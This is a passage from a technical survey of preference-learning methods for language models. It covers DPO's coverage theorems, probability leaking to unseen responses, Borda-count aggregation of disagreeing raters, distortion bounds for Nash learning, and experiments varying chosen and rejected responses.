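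Formatting, like length, is easy to detect, and BA-DPO can correct for it once a developer specifies it. Flattery and false confidence can't be measured by a simple count because they depend on context. "You're right" can be accurate or flattering depending on the user, and a confident tone is a fault only if the answer is wrong or uncertain. To penalise either, a developer must first have a person or a model judge which responses show it. The loss can use these new judgements just as it uses length, but any errors in them carry over into the trained policy.

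## Proofs about responses missing from the data

Even if every label in the dataset is correct, nobody has judged the responses missing from it. Two theorems about how DPO treats those responses seem to contradict each other. One implies that DPO can give them a large share of the probability, and the other implies that their probability never changes.

### Two coverage conditions

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how well the reference policy must cover the possible responses for training on stored pairs to be safe. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward $r^*$ lies between $-R$ and $R$. They measure a policy by $J(\pi)$, the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, computed with the true reward.

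Global coverage requires a finite constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by the smallest reference probability of any response. Coverage within a KL ball is a weaker condition because the ratio must stay below a constant $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most κ. $C_\kappa$ is therefore never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

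The proofs then assume that DPO has learned well where it had data. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the squared error of its implicit reward is at most ε. This is a generous assumption, since comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If global coverage holds as well, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The factor $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ comes from converting an average error on the reference policy's responses into an average error on the trained policy's responses. If global coverage fails, some policy meets the same accuracy condition but has $J=-\infty$. Global coverage is therefore sufficient and necessary for a guarantee of this kind.

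### A counterexample with three responses

The proof of failure uses one prompt and three responses. Let β be 1, and let the reference policy assign probability 1/2 to each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 0 to $y_3$. The true rewards are 1 for $y_1$ and 0 for $y_2$. Suppose the implicit reward underestimates both by 0.1, so its mean squared error is only 0.01.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
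| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Policy with both rewards 0.1 too low | 0.661 | 0.243 | 0.095 |

Lowering a response's reward by 0.1 multiplies its probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The probabilities of the two covered responses now add up to 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 must go to $y_3$. Since the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is $-\infty$. The DPO loss is the same for the last two rows of the table because the reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the same in both.

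IPO also depends only on the gap and fails in the same way, even when a policy minimises its exact loss with unlimited data. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline contrastive losses share the problem, but prove it only for these two.

Zeng and colleagues reproduce a simpler example, in which the data contain one pair of responses and $y_1$ always beats $y_2$. Any policy that assigns zero probability to $y_2$ and splits the probability between $y_1$ and an unseen response $y_3$ minimises the DPO loss, so they conclude that DPO should not be applied when coverage is poor. That example is easy to dismiss because a response that always wins implies an infinite reward gap, but Song and colleagues' version works with bounded rewards.

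The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. Moving 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$ can lower the expected true reward by at most $0.095\times 2R$. If $y_3$ were the best answer available, the move would raise the reward, but $J$ would still be $-\infty$. The theorem is about straying from the reference policy and is much weaker evidence about the quality of the answers.

### Why controlling the divergence takes fresh samples

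The KL divergence in $J$ averages the log ratio over the trained policy's own responses. An average over stored responses has no term for $y_3$, even if we reweight them. But fifty responses sampled from the faulty policy include $y_3$ at least once with probability 99.3%. These samples don't need labels, because the two models' probabilities are enough to compute the log ratio.

The reverse quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate it from stored data. It rises from 0.12 for the optimal policy to 0.22 for the faulty one, enough to show that the covered responses have lost probability. But it barely changes if the reference probability of $y_3$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, while the same fall quadruples the contribution of $y_3$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

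### The guarantee for online reinforcement learning

RLHF samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples. Suppose its reward model never gives a score outside the range from $-R'$ to $R'$. Leaving the reference policy can then gain at most $2R'$ in predicted reward, so the best policy can't pay a penalty larger than that:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

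The policy stays inside a KL ball of known size, so coverage within that ball is enough. If the reward model is as accurate on the reference policy's responses as DPO's implicit reward was, Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The result depends heavily on the bound on the reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing caps DPO's implicit reward, which is a log ratio. They also prove that DPO would have the same guarantee if it excluded every policy with a divergence above $2R'/\beta$. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on divergence, which takes samples to enforce, but not a separate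 reward model.

### From zero probability to very small probability

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking the counterexample can't occur. Huang and colleagues also rule it out by convention, setting DPO's objective to $-\infty$ for any policy that can produce a response that the reference policy cannot.

The problem is milder but remains if $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million and a true reward of zero, and the faulty policy stays the same. That policy's KL divergence is then 1.10 instead of infinite, compared with 0.11 for the optimal policy. Its $J$ is −0.44, compared with 0.62 for the optimal policy and 0.50 for the reference policy, so training has made the policy worse by this measure. The change barely affects the accuracy condition. The mean squared error is still about 0.01, because the error on $y_3$ has a weight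 of only one in a million.

The constants in the theorems become enormous. A 100-token response whose tokens have an average probability of about one-half has a total probability near $10^{-30}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{30}$. The RLHF guarantee is better but also loose. With a reward model bounded by $R'$, the ideal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to $e^{2R'/\beta}$, which is about 485 million when $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence can still allow exponential amplification of errors, so they have to assume that $C_\kappa$ is reasonably small. The theorems rank the two methods without predicting the size of the gap for any real model.

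Another of their constructions shows how much the cap on rewards matters. If a response has a reference probability of 1 in 160,000, overestimating its reward by 20 adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. When all true rewards are zero and β is 1, the resulting policy gives that response a probability of 99.97%. Capping the predicted reward at 5 reduces this to 0.09%. With β at 0.1, a more common value, the cap would have to be 0.5 for the same result.

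All these failures are worst cases. Song and colleagues prove that a bad policy can fit the covered responses well, but not that gradient descent will produce one.

### A theorem in which unseen responses stay put

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, look at the training steps themselves. Their theorem concerns a good response $y_h$ that never appears in the comparisons. After a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss,

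$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h\mid x)=\pi_t(y_h\mid x).$$

They infer that DPO can't promote good behaviour that the dataset lacks, however low the loss gets.

The theorem is stated for a model with ordinary parameters, but the proof updates each response's log ratio separately, using the derivative of the loss with respect to that log ratio alone. This is equivalent to giving each response its own parameter, with none shared between responses. The proof also drops second-order terms in the learning rate, which is reasonable at rates around $10^{-5}$.

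Even without shared parameters, the result fails when probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response 50%, the rejected one 30% and an unseen one 20%. A step raises the chosen response's logit (its score before normalisation) by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1. The unseen response's logit doesn't change, but its probability falls to 19.5%. If the chosen response had started at 30% and the rejected one at 50%, the unseen response's probability would have risen to 20.3%. To first order, it stays the same only when the two compared responses are equally likely.

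Song and colleagues simulated this case with 500 unrelated responses and 10,000 comparisons among half of them. The average probability of the other half rose during DPO training. It should fall if the policy has one logit per response, starts uniform and is trained by plain gradient descent. Each step then adds to one logit exactly what it takes from another, and spreading the covered responses' logits apart around a fixed average increases their total probability. Some other detail must explain the rise. Song and colleagues call their policies softmax, but the formula they print has no exponential, and a policy of that form can behave as they report.

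A narrower version of Pan and colleagues' claim holds. The DPO loss contains no term for an unseen response, so that response's probability changes only as a by-product of changes to other responses. Their formula for the policy that minimises the loss supports this. It multiplies each reference probability by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies with which a response appears as chosen and as rejected. For an unseen response, the fraction is 0/0, so this factor is undefined.

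### Extrapolation through shared features

Language models use nearly all the same parameters for every response. Song and colleagues represent this with a linear example, in which each response has two features and its logit under the policy is a weighted sum of them. The data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The last column gives the ideal DPO policy for β = 1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Reference policy | DPO policy |
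|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| $y_2$ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| $y_3$, unseen | (0, 1) | 10 | 33.3% | 98.9% |

Song and colleagues print the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make $y_3$ the worst response. But they describe $y_3$ as the optimal response, so the table lists the weights as 1 and 10.

Both responses in the data lose almost all their probability to the unseen best response, $y_3$, so likelihood displacement is the desired outcome in this setting. DPO correctly favors $y_3$ because $y_2$ lies halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$. In the comparisons, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by 4.5, so under a linear model $y_3$ beats $y_2$ by another 4.5. The data have global coverage in the linear sense, meaning that the responses in the data span the feature space, even if some responses are missing. In a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features,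 DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data.

Now suppose the true reward of $y_3$ is −10. The comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ are unchanged, so DPO produces the same policy and gives a terrible response 98.9% probability. The data determine the direction only if we assume that reward is linear in these two features. In a familiar example, judges prefer medium answers to short ones, and a model may extrapolate to very long ones. Those comparisons don't show whether judges would prefer the very long answers too.

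The contradiction is only apparent, because Pan and colleagues' theorem describes responses that have nothing in common, while training a neural network routinely changes the probability of unseen responses. In Kim and colleagues' one-step experiment, a reworded copy of a chosen response gained probability without being in the training pair. But when the loss has no term for a response, the network's learned features determine whether its probability rises or falls, and those features may not match what judges want.

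### Explicit pessimism

An algorithm can at least discount reward estimates that extrapolate beyond the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of the theory, describes the principle of pessimism, which ranks options by the low end of their plausible range. If one response has an estimated reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1, a pessimistic method chooses the second, because its low end is 0.6 and the first's is 0.4. The method's guarantee depends only on how far it underestimates the best policy, so the data need to cover one good policy instead of all policies. This condition is called single-policy coverage.

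Song and colleagues knew of an earlier pessimistic algorithm with such a guarantee but considered it computationally intractable. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) explains that the algorithm has to estimate the set of reward functions consistent with the data and then optimise against the worst of them, which doesn't scale to language models. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't achieve a single-policy guarantee because the KL penalty is too weak. χPO has one, but it assumes the stored responses came from the reference policy.

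*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. It scores every response by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one. A response that only one model favours therefore gets little probability. The quantity $C^*=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{data}}]$ measures how well the data cover a comparison policy $\pi^*$. It is the average ratio from the χPO analysis, with the unknown source of the stored responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, in place of the reference policy. PEPO's shortfall against $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ pairs and does not depend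 on how well the data cover other policies.

The proof applies to a tabular model, which treats every response as unrelated to the rest. Its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, which exceeds $10^{500}$ for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. At that size, the theorem would require an ensemble of over 8,000 models. Barla and colleagues used two or three in their main experiments and combined them token by token instead of by whole responses.

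Those experiments still went well. The models trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many other models. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at its best epoch.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with SFT term | 69.7 | 72.4 |

Plain DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. PEPO uses no new responses or judgements, so this is evidence that the stored pairs contained more usable information than DPO extracted. The theorem doesn't explain the result, because its assumptions differ too much from the experimental conditions. The tabular proof also leaves out the risk that the models, which all start from the same weights, agree on the same wrong extrapolation.

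Pessimism also has the drawback of avoiding $y_3$ whether it is good or bad. If the best policy relies on a response that the data never contain, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. Telling a good $y_3$ from a bad one requires judgements of $y_3$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses training in which a judge can label fresh responses. With a fixed source of responses, the error falls only in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures coverage and $n$ counts comparisons. With on-policy DPO, the error falls much faster, because each batch improves the policy, which then generates more informative responses for the next batch. This proof also assumes a simplified model with linear features.

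### Predictions for real models

Leaked probability should show up in samples from the trained policy but not in the loss on stored pairs, even held-out pairs from the same source. The leak should also matter more when the stored responses come from a narrow source or from models unlike the one being trained.

Changing the loss should help a model produce new kinds of good answers mainly when those answers share features with the compared responses. Preferences about tone or layout probably carry over to unseen responses fairly well, since the same features recur in almost every pair. We have less reason to expect the model to find a correct method of solving a problem when every attempt in the data uses a wrong one.

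These theorems don't show how often a trained network extrapolates in the right direction, because that depends on features nobody has specified. They also don't show how much of online training's advantage comes from limiting divergence. Song and colleagues built HyPO to add that limit to DPO, but it still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

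## Proofs about information that comparisons do not carry

Even with perfect coverage, where raters compare every possible response any number of times, each comparison records only which response the rater preferred, not how much better it was. Most datasets also don't record who the rater was. Both omissions matter when raters disagree because they want different things, rather than because labels were flipped at random.

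### Borda count

Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in the 18th century. Applied to preference data, it scores a response $y$ by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random response $z$ from the dataset:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\,p(y\succ z)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of responses in the data and $p(y\succ z)$ is the share of votes for $y$ over $z$.

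A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in this order. Let every response have its own free score $r(y)$, and let the data be unlimited. The derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\,]=B(y).$$

The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. DPO minimises the same loss with implicit rewards as the scores. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count: a response with a higher count has a higher probability relative to its reference probability.

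Borda count gives the same ranking as the reward if all raters share one reward function, but if they don't, its ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues take that average as the goal because any other weighting would count some people more than others.

Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater. One gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, another gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so DPO ranks them first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason aligned models can feel like "the safe average".

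### How sampling can change the winner

Shirali and colleagues also give an example with two equally common rater types and three responses.

| Response | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best response on average is $y_2$. It beats $y_1$ in 50.2% of comparisons, because the two types' strong preferences almost cancel. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57.5% of the time and $y_2$ only 52.0%. More comparisons with $y_3$ therefore help $y_1$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data, the Borda counts are:

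| Share of $y_3$ in the data | $B(y_1)$ | $B(y_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 |
| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 |

The response that DPO ranks first changes from $y_2$ to $y_1$ when the share of $y_3$ exceeds about 0.037. The calculation is exact and assumes unlimited data in which every response appears, so neither more comparisons nor better coverage would prevent the switch.

The switch itself barely changes the policy. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO makes $y_2$ only about 4% more likely than $y_1$ when the share is 0.02, while the policy that is best for the average reward would make $y_2$ about 148 times as likely as $y_1$. The larger error is that DPO makes the two responses nearly equally likely on both sides of the switch.

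A developer can correct for uneven sampling by reweighting the pairs. But giving all three responses equal weight makes the ranking stable but wrong, with $y_1$ first at 0.524 against 0.507. Near-duplicates, such as many paraphrases of $y_3$, can shift the fitted rewards in the same way as uneven sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones, which keeps the rewards stable when someone adds another paraphrase. This loss needs no new judgements, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

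Real reward models also share parameters between responses, which can cause another failure. Halpern and colleagues review a proof covering a broad class of losses, including Bradley-Terry's. For each loss in the class, a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first, so switching to another loss in the class does not remove the risk.

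### What anonymous votes leave open

Suppose one rater in ten prefers answer A to answer B by 6 points, and the other nine prefer B by 0.22 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins half of the comparisons, though its average reward is 0.4 points higher. If the names are swapped, B is better by 0.4 points and the vote is still 50/50. As with the 70/30 vote, the data are the same in both cases, so no change of loss or weights can distinguish them.

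Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses and two types of rater, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. This is because the sigmoid is curved, so once a rater strongly prefers A, an even stronger preference hardly changes the chance of a vote for A. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if that chance rose linearly with the reward gap.

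### What identified raters add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous binary votes identify only the overall preference, while repeated labels from the same person also identify how much of the disagreement is persistent. For example, a single anonymous vote between A and B splits 50/50 both when everyone is indifferent and when two equal camps hold strong opposing views. Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes these populations, because indifferent raters repeat their answer half the time and raters with strong views almost always do.

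Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. Let $\Delta$ be one rater's reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ its average over raters. DPO in effect assumes that the vote share is $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. A better approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement moves the vote towards 50%. In the one-in-ten example, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 59.9%, and correcting this with the true variance gives 51.6%, close to the actual 50%.

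But the method has to estimate the variance from how often a rater's two labels agree, and that estimate is too low when preferences are strong, again because the sigmoid flattens. In the example, the estimate would be about 0.48 instead of 3.48, and the corrected figure would be 58.7%. This may be why Shirali and colleagues got better results in simulations when they multiplied the correction by a factor greater than one, the theoretical value.

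Labels from every rater type allow an exact solution. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

where $u$ runs over the types. The product turns separate rewards into their sum, which has the same order as their average. In the example with three responses, type A prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by 5 and type B prefers $y_2$ by 6. Unanimous verdicts favour $y_2$ 73% of the time, which correctly reflects a total lead of 1. But the two types agree on fewer than one in 100 of these comparisons, and the method discards the rest.

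Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any DPO-style loss that reaches the right policy in the limit must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use those pairs by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the data and then running DPO. This takes more training and storage, and it requires knowing each rater's type.

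They tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. However, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Real raters would have to supply those extra labels, or the developer would lose the pairs. This is the method's main drawback, and the 4.3-point gain does not account for it.

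In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary RLHF can recover the average preference if weights are chosen separately for each rater and query, but that anonymous weights cannot achieve this in general. In the one-in-ten example, raising the minority's share of the votes from 10% to about 28% gives the right reward gap. To do this, the developer has to know which votes came from the minority and how strongly its members feel, which the anonymous file doesn't record.

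### Queries as voters

This kind of failure can occur even when people agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume a single true utility for each answer and a labeller who always picks the better one. They model a pretrained language model as a set of strategies for answering queries. In this setup, further training only changes when the model uses each strategy, and the model cannot identify the best strategy for every query.

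In their analogy, each query is a voter and each strategy is a candidate. A query "prefers" the strategy that answers it best. The table adds specific numbers to one of their examples.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

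Borda count gives a strategy two points for coming first on a query and one for coming second. If the model must use one strategy for all three queries, C is best, but Borda count picks A. Lowering C's utility to 0.5 on every query would make A best without changing any comparison, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can tell the two cases apart.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some utility function leaves the trained model worse than the best attainable one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, $\sqrt{m}$ is 10, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. The result holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited comparisons during training.

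Assuming noiseless labels removes information about the strength of preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90/10 vote indicates a larger gap between two options than a 60/40 vote, but a perfect labeller would pick the preferred option every time in both cases. Zhao and colleagues accept that noise can reveal the strength of a preference if it follows a known rule of the right form. They doubt that developers can verify such a rule, and they prove that a different, equally natural rule allows a loss of order $m$.

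### Why backtracking may suffer

Strategy C resembles a cautious habit that helps on hard problems but slightly hurts performance on easy ones. The paper's main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or abandon a line of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found that most of it was unnecessary. A model that can't predict when it will err may still do best by backtracking often.

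Suppose a direct strategy solves 70% of problems, and a backtracking strategy solves those and another 10%. A labeller picks the correct answer if only one is correct, and otherwise the shorter one. The direct strategy, whose answers are shorter, wins 90% of the comparisons despite being less accurate.

To test whether labellers penalise backtracking, Zhao and colleagues found two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The result supports one step of the argument. However, because both answers were always correct, the test left out comparisons in which backtracking would have improved the answer. The researchers also did not train a model on these preferences.

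The proposed remedies change the judgements. Raters could declare a tie unless one answer is much better, or follow instructions to reward useful habits that the developer already knows about. The most general remedy is to collect a small number of numerical scores. Earlier work on voting shows that a number proportional to $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

### Distortion and Nash-style learning

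Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the choice of objective still matters when the data lack the necessary information. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that a method can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$. A larger $k$ means more decisive choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

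$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

The hard case resembles the one-in-ten example, with a small minority that cares a great deal and a majority that cares slightly.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each produces a response and the preferred response wins. The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, that policy chooses randomly among the three.

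The proof of the guarantee is short. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(k(u-v))-\tfrac12\le k\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(k)-\frac12}{k}.$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over those comparisons shows that the highest average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the limit above.

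DPO's guarantee is weaker. Without a limit on KL divergence, the best bound Gölz and colleagues prove for DPO is the square of the Nash bound.

| $k$ | Nash learning | Upper bound for DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

DPO's true worst case may be better than the figure in the last column, but for large $k$ it is at least about $k$, which is twice the Nash figure. With a KL limit, DPO's distortion can grow exponentially in $k$, while the Nash bound stays the same. The exponential case requires stored responses whose distribution differs greatly from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly DPO can do when the two distributions match.

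Nash learning fixes only some of the problems in the earlier examples. It picks $y_2$ whatever the share of $y_3$, because $y_2$ beats both other responses head to head. But it also picks the medium summary, which narrowly beats the long and short ones despite its lower average reward. In practice, Nash learning usually trains a policy against responses from the policy's own recent versions, using a preference model to compare them, so it requires fresh responses as well as a new objective.

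### How much ordinary training loses

The worst cases combine a minority with strong preferences, a majority with weak ones and sometimes very uneven sampling. To check how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%).

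Borda count and Nash learning also often agree. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) used both rules to choose among 64 sampled responses to each prompt. In 73.8% of these sets, the Borda winner also beat every other response head to head, so both rules chose the same response. On HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, Nash selection had a win rate 4.0% higher than selection by a reward model's score. But Borda selection came close to Nash selection when both used the same preference model, so much of that gain probably comes from the preference model.

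Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated losses from real people's choices. They prove that, if utilities are linear in known features, RLHF on anonymous labels has the same average effect on each person as answering every query by following a randomly chosen labeller. With perfectly decisive labellers who all have equal weight, its worst-case distortion is unbounded. The measured losses, relative to the policy with the highest average utility, were far smaller:

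| Choices | Loss of average utility |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

Losing a quarter of the achievable benefit is still substantial for language models. Some of this loss comes from randomness, since a policy that follows randomly chosen labellers sometimes gives the minority's answer even when the majority's is better overall. A less random policy might recover part of the loss without new data. The figures also depend on simple models of each person's preferences, which used 15 features for language-model responses.

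A policy can do well on average but poorly for some groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison from each person in the training set. They assumed perfectly decisive choices, for which the theoretical bound is infinite, but Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-off group was only 1.28. Serving the coffees at random did better for that group, at 1.12, because a policy fitted to the whole population moved away from what some groups liked. When the policy could use each person's group memberships, its average distortion for the worst-off group fell to 1.08.

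## Experiments that change the data and keep the loss

If the stored comparisons lack information that a policy needs, a developer can look for better ones. In two series of experiments, researchers trained the same starting model with DPO on different sets of pairs and reached conclusions that appear to conflict. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. But in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved the model with chosen responses that were, on average, no better than its own.

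### The policy that minimises DPO's loss

Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss holds even if judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the two responses in a pair come independently from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt.

Take two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits the gap between implicit rewards to the logarithm of these odds:

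$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

Since the implicit reward is β times a log ratio, the policy must be

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. The first makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. With β at 1, the trained policy gives it a probability of 69%. With β at 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10 and the probability is 99.97%.

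Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. They cite the case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, in which the formula gives exactly $\pi_w$. But β is usually much smaller. With β at 0.1 in the same case, if a response makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 50% of the reference policy's, the formula gives it a probability of 98%. The policy can therefore go well beyond its chosen examples in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones.

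The independence assumption fails in most datasets labeled by a judge, because the judge compares the two responses before picking a winner. It holds when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, which is how Geng and colleagues built their data.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model based on Llama 3.1, on 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

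| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
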